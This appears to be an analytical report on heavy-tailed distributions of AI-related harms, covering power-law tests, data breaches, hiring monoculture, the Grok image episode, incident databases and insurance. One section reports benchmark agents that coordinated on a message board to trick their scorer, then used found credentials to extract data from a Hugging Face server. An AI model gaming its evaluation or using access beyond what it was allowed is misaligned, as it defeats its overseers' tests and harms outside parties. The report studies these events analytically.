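An analyst can fit a power law to any data, so after the analyst chooses a threshold and estimates α, Clauset and colleagues' procedure tests whether the power law is plausible. The analyst simulates thousands of datasets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each and measures how far each dataset lies from its own fit. If 10% or fewer of the simulated datasets fit at least as badly as the real data, the analyst rejects the power law.

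Passing this test is weak evidence for a power law when data are scarce. In simulations with 100 values or fewer, data drawn from exponential and lognormal distributions usually passed too. The third step therefore compares the power law with other distributions by calculating which makes the data more likely and whether the difference could be due to chance.

The lognormal is usually the most serious alternative to a power law. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together, as when a company grows by a random percentage each year. It is heavy-tailed too, but its mean and variance are always finite.

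A lognormal and a power law can agree closely over the range of the data and still give very different probabilities beyond it. For example, under a lognormal with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on the natural logarithmic scale, events above 1,000 are about 39 times rarer than events above 100. A power law with α of about 1.6 gives the same ratio. With each further tenfold increase in size, the probability of a larger event falls by a factor of 39 again under the power law, but by about 130 and then 480 under the lognormal. If the two distributions match at 100 and 1,000, the power law therefore gives a probability about 40 times as high for events above 100,000.

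Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets suspected of following power laws. They rejected the power law for seven. The lognormal fitted significantly better than the power law for the strength of Californian earthquakes, visits to websites, links to websites and the number of phone calls customers received. For most of the others, including wars, terrorist attacks and blackouts, the test could not distinguish between the two distributions. Only word frequencies in *Moby Dick* gave convincing support for a power law.

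The choice of distribution matters to someone who needs the probability of an event larger than any on record. It hardly matters for some other purposes, such as finding how much of last year's harm came from the worst 1% of incidents, which a monitor can calculate without fitting any distribution.

### Data breaches

Two studies of stolen and leaked personal data show how much can depend on that choice. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) analysed 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, from 2007 to early 2015. Fewer than a tenth of known breaches were this large, but they accounted for over 99% of the records. The best fit was a power law with an upper limit and an α that fell from 0.57 to 0.37, which means the tail was growing heavier.

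In *Hype and heavy tails*, by contrast, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) tested more than 20 distributions on 2,253 American breaches of all sizes and rejected all but the lognormal. They found no trend in size over ten years, either for all breaches or for those above 500,000 records. In their view, the power-law tail that an earlier study had found in similar data was indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal. The number of breaches per day followed a negative binomial distribution, so these data combine clustered counts with heavy-tailed sizes.

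They also showed that such data can easily suggest a trend where there is none. The figures in a security company's report implied that exposed records had risen by 282% in one year, even after a large error was corrected. In simulations where the underlying risk stayed constant, 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons showed a rise of that size.

The two models differ widely on the largest breaches. Under Wheatley and colleagues' model for 2015, one in ten breaches above 50,000 records exceeds 10 million. The United States had about 50 breaches a year above 50,000 records, which would mean about five a year above 10 million. Edwards and colleagues put the chance of at least one breach that large in the following year at 53.6%.

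The lognormal seems less reliable for events of that size. The largest breaches visibly departed from the curve that Edwards and colleagues fitted. In 2015, the health insurer Anthem lost 80 million records and the dating site Ashley Madison lost 37 million, but two breaches of those sizes occurred in the same year in only about 1% of the researchers' simulations. The lognormal could still pass their test because they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is not very sensitive at the extremes, so a distribution can pass by fitting nearly all incidents well even if it is wrong about the few that cause most of the harm.

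Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, returned to the dispute with newer data and found that breaches by outside hackers were becoming both more frequent and larger. In spring 2018 they forecast how many records hackers would take in the United States in the second half of the year. Their median forecast was 0.5 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The outcome was close to the median, which is mildly encouraging. But one ordinary half-year hardly tests the 5% estimate, because a forecast with a much lighter tail could have had the same median.

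### Cyber losses and wars

Estimates differ on whether cyber losses have a finite mean. Chen and Wang cite studies that put α between 0.6 and 0.7 (the same range found in studies of losses from nuclear accidents), which implies an infinite mean. But Dacorogna and colleagues found a very heavy tail with a finite mean in complaints to the French gendarmerie. Those complaints came mostly from individuals, while at least one of the other cyber studies used a database of companies' operational losses.

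Data quality may matter as much as the choice of method. About 71% of the French complaints recorded no financial loss or a loss of zero. Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest amounts by hand against the written descriptions. Most of the errors were missing decimal points, which turned a loss of €500.00 into one of €50,000. An error like this barely affects the median, but it puts a minor fraud among the most extreme events, which every estimate of α relies on.

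*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims to study cyber events that hit several organizations at once. It found more than 150 such events between 2020 and 2024. It measured their size by the number of organizations that claimed, because insurance limits hide the full financial loss. A power law passed Clauset and colleagues' plausibility test. Events ten times as large were five to seven times rarer, which implies an α of roughly 0.7 to 0.85.

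From this, Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data should happen about once in 206 years and cost between $100 billion and $250 billion. The frequency follows because two tenfold increases in size make an event 25 to 49 times rarer than one that happens about once in five years. The estimate assumes that the power law still holds at 100 times the size of the largest event in the data, and that the number of claimants is a good guide to cost.

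War records go back further but are also few. Clauset and colleagues examined 115 wars between 1816 and 1980, measuring each by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries involved. The 70 wars above their threshold gave an α of about 0.7, with a standard error of 0.2. A power law and a lognormal were both plausible, so the data do not show whether the mean is infinite, as it is for a power law with this α, or finite, as it is for a lognormal.

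### What an upper limit changes

A war cannot kill more people than are alive, so the mean severity of wars must be finite. The same is true of any harm to a finite population. A power law that stops at a maximum has a finite mean and variance whatever its α, but this does not necessarily solve the problem.

But the mean then depends heavily on the maximum. In the simplest of Wheatley and colleagues' models for large data breaches, α is 0.47 and no breach can exceed 152 million records. The mean is 3.1 million records, but it would be infinite without the limit.

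They had statistical evidence for a limit, since the largest breaches were closer together in size than an unlimited power law would predict. They also found that the limit was rising, to about 200 million by 2015, and warned that a different kind of breach might exceed it. Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion people at the time. Replacing 152 million with that number in their formula raises the mean to about 10 million, with the same 619 recorded breaches.

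A limit that someone enforces is more useful than one inferred from past events. If a company's payment system blocks any refund above $500, the largest possible loss from a single refund is $500, and no one has to estimate it from the tail. But the limit applies only to what the system blocks. If the system doesn't also limit the total, a chatbot that wrongly grants 10,000 refunds of $500 would still cost the company $5 million.

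## Why would AI harms cluster, and where does the comparison with disease fail?

In an epidemic, clusters form because some people shed more virus or meet more people than others. AI harms can cluster for several other reasons, most of which don't involve anything passing from one victim to the next.

### Shared models and shared errors

Suppose each of a company's thousand chatbots has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, about ten chatbots will have one, and the number will almost always be between 3 and 20. If all thousand run on the same model, the average is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none of them has the flaw and a 1% chance that they all do.

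In one real case, the hiring software vendor pymetrics had job applicants play online games, and its models recommended or rejected them based on how they played. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company. If one of these models rejected someone for one company, it would reject the same person for the others that used it.

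Errors can also coincide when institutions use different but similar models. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Of the people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if each decision were independent and had that same chance of rejection, about 0.02% of these applicants would have been rejected for all ten.

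Part of that gap must come from differences between applicants and from the jobs they chose. To examine the choice of jobs, Bommasani and colleagues ran every applicant through every model and found that each would have received at least one recommendation. But in simulations where people applied more widely, an applicant still needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and the pattern of rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers invented the applicants, who may differ from each other less than real ones do.

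The pymetrics data also show how an average can hide concentration. Across all applications, the models recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants. American regulators may suspect discrimination when that ratio is below 80%. It was below 80% in about 11% of positions, and those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

Language models might produce stronger effects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used one model and the same job description, 75% would get none, because every employer would choose the same applicants. Some of these shared rejections may be correct, since different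 models can recognize the same weak application.

More shared rejections do not necessarily mean more total harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly turned down for jobs and learned that every firm he had applied to used the same algorithm, which seemingly marked him down for a mental health condition. The paper focuses on who ultimately gets the jobs. If the number of vacancies is fixed, someone else gets the job that Behm did not, so monoculture affects who is out of work more than it affects the number of people out of work. It can still increase total harm, because ten rejections probably do more damage when they all fall on one person who never finds work than when they are spread across ten people who each find another job.

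### A product change: Grok

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, a chatbot that replies publicly to users of the social network X. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that to make and spread a fake intimate image of a real person, an abuser used to have to find a specialized tool, upload a picture of the target, generate the image in private and then distribute it somewhere else. With Grok, one public request did all of this.

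On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson's 2026 New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They also reported a separate estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Bouchaud had sampled images from a slightly earlier period for AI Forensics in *Grok Unleashed*.

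| Estimate | Images examined | Period | Finding | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal attire | Not estimated |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualized images of men, women or children | 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women | 1.8 million |

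The totals differ partly because the newspaper counted only women and chose a conservative estimate. The Center's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear and did not test for consent, so its figure is not a count of non-consensual images. The OECD nevertheless describes it as one in its public incident monitor, which has a single entry for the whole episode, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). The Center based its estimate of 23,000 images of children on 101 such images in its sample. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

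The surge seems to have come mainly from greater use. The number of images rose 14-fold, while Bouchaud's 53%, from a period mostly before Musk's post, lies between the two later percentages. This comparison is rough because the definitions differ, but a monitor who watched only the percentage of harmful images could have missed most of the change.

On January 8, X restricted the feature to paying users. About a week later, it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. These limits did not cover Grok's own app and website.

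### Harm that continues until someone stops it

Public authorities can apply one automated decision to an entire population, as with the discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. An algorithm can apply the same bias to every file until someone stops it, so it can harm more families than a prejudiced official, who can harm only those whose files they handle.

The shape of the tail depends on how the harm grows before a faulty system is switched off. Suppose officials have a 50% chance each month of discovering the fault and switching the system off. If the system harms 100 families a month, the chance of exceeding a given total halves with every additional 100 families, so the tail is exponential. But if the total doubles every month because more offices adopt the system, the chance halves each time the total doubles, so the tail follows a power law with α = 1.

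If officials had a 75% chance of stopping the system each month, α would be 2. An incident ten times as large would then be 100 times rarer instead of ten times rarer. Faster detection can therefore make the tail lighter as well as reduce the average harm. The power law ends once the system covers the whole population. This calculation is only an illustration, since benefit systems may not spread so regularly.

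### Agents that influence one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the evaluator METR and the research organization Redwood Research, reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

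OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task started a message board on a shared internal system. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted, and within six hours, 76 had. By July 13, about 1,200 had taken part, many of them from new batches that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11. The agents spent most of their effort on ways to trick the benchmark's automatic scorer.

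This search led them to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they hoped to find information about the scorer. One agent found working login credentials on July 10 and a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server early the next morning. After another agent confirmed the method, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 took part. Many stopped at the same time early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

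California officials placed this incident below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The agents clearly influenced one another. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that gave the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues judge that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the results alone.

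Common causes also mattered. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model, and many had impossible tasks. The founder of the main message board did not know that a smaller one had appeared about five hours earlier. Many copies of one model in the same situation would probably have tried similar things even without contact. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made errors, so the details are less certain than the overall course of events.

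### Chains and common causes

In an epidemic, each case can cause further cases, and R describes the resulting chains. Most AI harm instead has a common cause, where one source harms many people and the victims don't pass the harm on. For example, a false fraud accusation against one family does not cause the accusation against the next. Epidemiologists also investigate common-cause outbreaks, such as food poisoning at a wedding, by looking for the contaminated dish.

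A partial safeguard achieves less against a common cause than against contagion. In an outbreak like Singapore's, with R = 1.63, halving transmission would bring R below 1, to about 0.8, and an introduced case would lead to a chain of only about five cases on average. Common-cause harm has no such threshold. Halving the rate at which a chatbot gives dangerous advice only halves the number of victims, and the remaining harm continues for as long as people use the chatbot. However, a developer that finds the flaw can correct every copy under its control at once, which no health authority can do with a virus.

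Some of the epidemiologists' statistics still apply. The negative binomial distribution requires only that sources cause harm at different rates, so k can describe incidents per chatbot or per user. But the usual methods for estimating k also assume that the sources are independent, and copies of one model are not independent. The formulas for chain sizes and for the chance that an outbreak dies out have no meaning unless one incident causes another.

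A reproduction number does make sense for self-spreading software, where R is the average number of further devices that each compromised device infects. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available AI models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. A demonstration provides little evidence about R on real networks, where owners repair and disconnect their machines.

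R can also describe harmful tools and methods that users copy from one another. During the Grok episode, The Guardian reported that users were coaching one another on prompts. If people who learn such a method pass it on to more than one other person on average, misuse can grow even if the product doesn't change.

To estimate R, a monitor would need to know who learned from whom. Once all the chains have ended, R is 1 minus the ratio of chains to cases. If 100 people misuse a tool and 40 of them thought of it independently, R is 0.6. A monitor with only a count of 100 users cannot distinguish this from 100 people who all saw the same announcement. Musk's post reached a large audience at once, so the growth that followed could look contagious even if no user had copied another.

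The comparison with disease only partly fits the agents' message board. An agent that joined after reading dozens of messages had no single source, so it doesn't fit neatly into a chain of transmission. The board also gained 53 agents in the first three hours but only 23 in the next three, whereas an unchecked epidemic speeds up early on.

### Tipping points

A tipping point, like growth before discovery, could produce a heavy tail. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system with a randomly fluctuating control parameter, which might represent computing resources, the system's autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. The system stays in a safe state and causes no damage while the parameter is below a critical value. When the parameter rises above that value, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a different state, causing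 damage that depends on how far it moves.

Let s be the amount by which the parameter exceeds the critical value. Perrier considers two ways damage might depend on s, with different consequences.

If the jump is largest just past the critical value, damage is proportional to s^(−c) for some positive number c. Damage greater than y then occurs only when s is smaller than about y^(−1/c). Ordinary fluctuations are roughly as likely to produce one very small s as another, so

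P(damage > y) ≈ constant × y^(−1/c)

This is a power law with α = 1/c. At c = 1, halving s doubles the damage, and the mean damage is infinite. Small fluctuations are enough to produce this heavy tail, but only because the model assumes that barely crossing the critical value does more damage than crossing it by a wide margin.

If damage instead grows with s, in proportion to s^c, it follows a power law only if the fluctuations in the parameter already do. In Perrier's main example, the distance the system moves grows with the square root of s. If damage is proportional to that distance, c is 0.5, and the tipping point makes the tail lighter, because fluctuations with a tail index (α) of 2 produce damage with a tail index of 4.

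The heavy tail therefore depends on the assumptions about the jump or the fluctuations. Perrier's model is theoretical and uses no incident data, so it shows how AI damage could become heavy-tailed but provides no evidence that it is.

### Harm with no dominant event

Much AI harm may be mild, chronic and spread over many people, according to Simon Mylius, a researcher who classifies AI incidents. He said in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that misinformation, loss of privacy and erosion of rights are less obvious in any one incident but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

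If wrong answers from AI cost each of 100 million users one dollar a month, the loss is $1.2 billion a year, yet hardly anyone would report losing a dollar. If much AI harm consists of small, unreported losses like these, a few events could dominate the incident records without causing most of the harm.

Misuse of Grok became more chronic after the January surge. Fontana and colleagues examined about 50,000 public conversations from February 19 to March 27 in which Grok had produced an image. In about 3% of them, a user had explicitly requested a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied. The daily share was usually in the low single digits and peaked slightly above 6%, so no single spike accounted for the total. However, a fifth of the users who made these requests were responsible for over half of them. In about 86% of these conversations, the user targeted one person. The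 3% is not comparable with January's 65%, because the January estimate included sexualized images that nobody had explicitly requested.

Small harms can also accumulate in one person. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. In one, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot persona. The researchers point out that such conversations can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. A monitor who rated each message separately might therefore find nothing severe.

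Jiao and colleagues also found that harm to an individual child often accompanied harm to a wider population, including children who had never used the system. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, students used an app to make fake nude images of classmates, who had no say in its use. The study counts reported incidents, so it cannot measure the many small harms that nobody reports. The view that these small harms outweigh the largest events is therefore plausible but untested.

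A mild harm may become serious if it reaches the same person repeatedly. One rejected job application usually does little damage, but pymetrics's models rejected some people ten times out of ten.

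## What do AI incident records show about concentration?

The main public collections of AI incidents mostly describe harm in words. Researchers have added severity ratings, but these only rank incidents, so the records cannot show what share of harm the worst 1% of incidents caused. Most recorded incidents are rated mild in most respects, which is what one would expect whether severity had a heavy tail or a light one.

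### The main collections

The AI Incident Database collects news stories and other reports that the public and experts submit, and groups reports about the same event into one incident. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). People review the entries in both this database and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. The OECD's monitor selects its entries automatically and defines an incident more broadly, so *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) excluded it and took 499 incidents from the other two collections.

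Both collections define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be "sudden". Li and colleagues point out that harms which build up over months or years are therefore unlikely to appear. Researchers cannot tell from these records whether such harms outweigh the largest events.

Reports often leave out how much harm occurred, or whether any did. In those cases Li and colleagues assumed the worst. When a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, for example, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered significant harm. This is a reasonable way to classify types of harm, but in a study of severity it would exaggerate the tail.

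The AI Incident Tracker, hosted by MIT, adds ratings to the AI Incident Database. A language model summarizes the reports on each incident and lists the harms, then, in a separate step, rates their severity from that list alone. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that he withheld the original reports from the second step because their commentary had led to errors. His version covered ten categories of harm, from physical harm to loss of privacy, and MIT now lists 13.

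After spot checks, Mylius estimated that the model's severity rating might differ from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. MIT now says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

Giudici and colleagues used an export of the tracker from June 10, 2026, when it contained 1,498 incidents. Each incident has three ratings from 0 to 5 in each of ten categories, one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm that the model infers from the description.

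### Mostly low ratings

For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) are rated 1, and only ten (0.7%) are rated 5. Many of the 1,166 probably had nothing to do with money, so these shares may make financial harm look more concentrated than it is. The first record in the export, about children and toxic content, is rated 3 for malicious content and 1 for physical harm, which suggests that a 1 can mean there was no harm of that type. Among incidents with a financial rating other than 1, the ten rated 5 make up about 3%.

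The records are also concentrated in a few types of incident. The tracker assigns 567 incidents (38%) to malicious actors, and MIT notes that the vast majority involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making deepfake videos. These are shares of incidents, and the shares of harm could be quite different. In the series of 296 deepfake incidents that Abraham and colleagues analysed, for example, an academic demonstration video counts as much as a multimillion-dollar fraud.

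Abraham and colleagues examined the severity of 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025. Of these, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so 96% were in the two lowest classes. The three substantial incidents were one involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian.

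That list omits fatal crashes involving a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. The ratings describe an incident's impact on national security, which Abraham and colleagues used as a substitute for severity while acknowledging that it is a poor one. The 96% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how injuries and deaths are distributed.

The weighted total counts each negligible incident as 1, each minor one as 3 and each substantial one as 10. The three substantial incidents make up 17% of this total. They would make up 41% if each class counted ten times as much as the one below. Nothing in the records shows which weights are right.

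The same 75 incidents show little evidence of clustering in time. The number of incidents per month had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75. Under the negative binomial variance formula, these values give a k of about 3, which is weak clustering. The negative binomial did not fit significantly better than a Poisson distribution, which predicts no incidents in 54% of months, close to the observed 57%.

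Elsewhere in the paper, Abraham and colleagues give variances 12 to 14 times the mean, apparently for series based on reports instead of incidents. The 75 incidents generated 565 reports, and one famous crash can account for many of them. Report counts may therefore measure how concentrated news coverage is.

Waymo and Cruise account for most of the 793 collisions that companies testing autonomous vehicles reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Without each company's mileage, we can't tell whether their cars were more dangerous or just drove more.

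### How many people were affected?

The number of people harmed would measure an incident's size better than a rating. MIT's *Number of People Affected* charts the medium- and high-severity incidents in which more than 1,000 or more than 1 million people were harmed or exposed to risk. The number of high-severity incidents that exposed over 1 million people rose sharply in 2024. Among incidents that harmed over 1,000 people, those involving malicious actors increased significantly over two years.

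An incident can expose far more people than it harms. A faulty update to an app with a million users exposes all of them, even if it harms only three. An analyst who mixed the two counts would find a tail that mostly reflected the apps' popularity.

Counts of people actually harmed could give a rough first estimate of the tail index, α. Suppose 100 incidents each harmed more than 1,000 people, and ten of those each harmed more than 1 million. Incidents a thousand times larger would then be ten times rarer, which implies an α of 1/3. If only one incident had harmed more than 1 million, α would be 2/3. However, two thresholds are not enough to show whether the tail follows a power law. The analyst would also have to include low-severity incidents, since a mild harm to a million people belongs in the tail too.

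### A score based on ranks

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for comparing categories of harm when severity can be ranked but not measured. The score is the area under a curve similar to a Lorenz curve. Severity levels are ranked from 1, the least severe, to M, the most severe. For each level, the horizontal axis shows the fraction of incidents at or below it, and the vertical axis shows its rank divided by M.

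A level with rank r that contains a fraction f of the incidents adds a strip of width f and average height (r − 1/2)/M. Adding up the strips gives

score = (average rank − 1/2) / M

The score is therefore effectively an average of the ranks. On a five-level scale, it is 0.5 whether every incident is at level 3 or half are at level 1 and half at level 5. The score cannot distinguish these two cases, though Vei and colleagues describe it as a measure of concentration. Averaging the ranks also treats every step between levels as equally large, which is the kind of assumption they designed the score to avoid.

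In their own application, Vei and colleagues ranked the victims instead of the incidents. They used 816 expert annotations of AIAAIC incidents, which recorded the type of harm and which of nine groups it affected. They ranked the groups from artists and content creators (lowest) to government and the general public (highest), and stressed that this order was only illustrative. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51.

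The result depends heavily on the order of the groups. Up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups hardly changed the ranking of harms, but across all possible orders, the score for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Someone who considers harm to an artist worse than harm to a government would reach a very different conclusion from the same annotations.

### What the Gini indices measure

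Giudici and colleagues applied the same score to the tracker, where the ranks do describe the severity of incidents. There are six possible ratings, so the formula above can convert each score into an average rating. The table shows these averages for direct harm in six of the ten categories, next to a Gini index that combines direct, indirect and inferred harm.

| Type of harm | Average direct rating (0 to 5) | Multidimensional Gini index |
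|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 1.40 | 0.370 |
| Financial | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Infrastructure | 1.01 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 1.00 | 0.461 |

The Gini index is highest in the category with the lowest average rating. Ranking all ten categories by Gini index gives the reverse of ranking them by average rating, except that financial harm and differential treatment swap places.

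The explanation lies in what the index compares. An ordinary Gini index for harm would compare incidents and show how unequal their severities are. Giudici and colleagues instead counted how many incidents had each rating from 1 to 5 and measured how unequal those five counts were. They did this for all three types of rating together. If a_is is the number of incidents with rating i in column s (direct, indirect or inferred) and ā_s is the average of the five counts in that column, then

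index = (1/150) × Σ_i Σ_j √( Σ_s (a_is − a_js)² / ā_s² )

where i and j each run over the five ratings, and 150 is twice the number of columns times the square of the number of ratings.

The index is 0 when every rating occurs equally often, and about 0.462 when every incident has the same rating for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Nearly all ratings for environmental harm are 1, so its index is very close to 0.462 and its average rating is about 1 for each of the three types. The index would also have been about 0.462 if every incident had been an environmental disaster rated 5 for all three types.

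The high value for environmental harm therefore means that recorded AI incidents hardly ever involve direct damage to the environment. It is not evidence that a few events cause most of the damage. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value does not by itself indicate greater severity or more people affected, but they suggest that categories with high values may deserve closer examination when authorities set priorities. If authorities used the index alone to do so, they would prioritise the types of harm with the least recorded damage.

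### Why five levels cannot reveal a tail index

If each severity level contains a tenth as many incidents as the level below and starts at ten times the loss, the tail index α is 1 and the mean is infinite. If each level instead starts at about three times the loss, α is 2 and the mean is finite. The incident counts are the same in both cases, so an analyst needs to know the loss at which each level starts, in dollars or people, to tell them apart.

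According to Mylius, the tracker's scale has quantifiable criteria, so an analyst could work out the boundaries for some categories. But the highest level gives a rating of 5 to every loss above its lower boundary, however large, and the differences among the largest events determine α. The ten incidents with the highest financial rating might have cost similar amounts, or one might have cost a hundred times as much as the other nine together.

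Neither Giudici and colleagues nor Abraham and colleagues fit a tail to incident severity. A good first step would be to find the actual losses in the ten highest-rated cases. This would take little work compared with the French study, for which researchers checked 1,100 cybercrime complaints by hand. But an estimate of α from ten losses would have a standard error of about a third of its value, and it could be even less accurate if the language model had wrongly placed two or three incidents in the top group.

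### Fewer incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates the trend in incidents per unit of use by dividing an index of incidents by an index of use. Each index averages several series, each measured relative to its own 2023 level where data for that year exist.

The incident index combines generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits about generative AI systems, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts and harmful content. The usage index combines counts of Gemini users, ChatGPT users and ChatGPT messages with the amount of text that models process and companies' spending on model access. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold while the usage index rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

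*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tests this result by leaving out one or two series at a time. With one series left out, the ratio in 2025 was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level, depending on the series. With two left out, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception measured incidents using only the two companies' own figures, which were incomplete for 2023.

The decline in incidents relative to AI use is fairly robust, but its size depends on the data used. When the paper compares incidents in the AI Incident Database with companies' spending, the ratio falls by 91% in two years. The only comparison that uses incidents and usage from the same company shows a much smaller decline. OpenAI's content-moderation figures rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations,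 in which case the true decline was larger. News coverage may also have failed to keep up with a rapidly growing number of incidents, which would make the decline in the public records look too large.

The incident index also combines lawsuits, which allege harm, with account bans, which may represent harm that a company prevented. A single event can easily dominate such counts. In 2024, OpenAI removed shared links to conversations in bulk after a policy change. These removals made up over 80% of the moderation actions it took on its own initiative that year, so the analysts excluded them.

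*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that three annual data points cannot establish a statistically significant trend and that the ratio does not measure how losses are distributed. If the incident index is roughly right and average severity has not changed, total harm nearly quadrupled while the ratio fell.

### Larger worst losses

The evidence that the worst losses are growing consists of individual cases. Besides Air Canada and the Minnesota solar company, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits, which it says could each settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. It also mentions models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. The paper attributes no losses to these models, so they are evidence of what future incidents could do.

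The largest recorded loss can rise without the tail becoming heavier, because the largest of many losses tends to be bigger than the largest of a few. For a power law, the typical maximum grows in proportion to the number of incidents raised to the power 1/α. If the number of incidents rises 3.8-fold, the typical maximum rises about 2.4-fold when α is 1.5 and about 3.4-fold when α is 1.1. To detect a change in the tail, an analyst would have to compare all losses above a fixed threshold in each year, using the same sources.

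A heavier tail is still plausible because companies are giving AI agents access to more valuable systems. An agent that can make payments can lose more money than a chatbot that only answers questions. The cases in the paper fit this explanation, but they are also consistent with AI use having grown while its risks stayed the same.

### What heavy tails do to insurance

By pooling the risks of thousands of customers, an insurer can usually predict its total claims quite well, even though no single company can predict whether its AI agent will cause a large loss next year. The insurer charges each customer the expected loss plus its costs, and holds extra capital in case claims are higher than expected. If losses are light-tailed, the capital it needs per customer falls quickly as the number of customers grows.

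*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that pooling can fail when one loss is larger than all the others together. The tail index, α, determines how badly it fails. For losses with a finite variance, the extra capital needed per policy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of policies. For a power law with α below 2, it changes roughly in proportion to the number of policies raised to the power 1/α − 1. The table shows the effect of growing from 100 to 10,000 independent policies while keeping the insurer's chance of running out of money the same.

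| Tail of the losses | Capital per policy with 10,000 policies, compared with 100 |
|---|---|
| Finite variance | 10% |
| α = 1.5 | 22% |
| α = 1.1 | 66% |
| α = 0.8 | 316% |

When α is 1.1, pooling still helps, but an insurer with a hundred times as many customers saves only a third of the capital per policy. When α is 0.8, each new customer makes the pool less safe. The expected loss is then infinite, so no premium based on it would be high enough, and the last row includes all the money the insurer must hold.

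These calculations assume that losses are independent, which is optimistic for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey in which three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. A serious flaw in one provider's model could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Adding customers who use the same model would not spread that risk, even if every individual loss were small.

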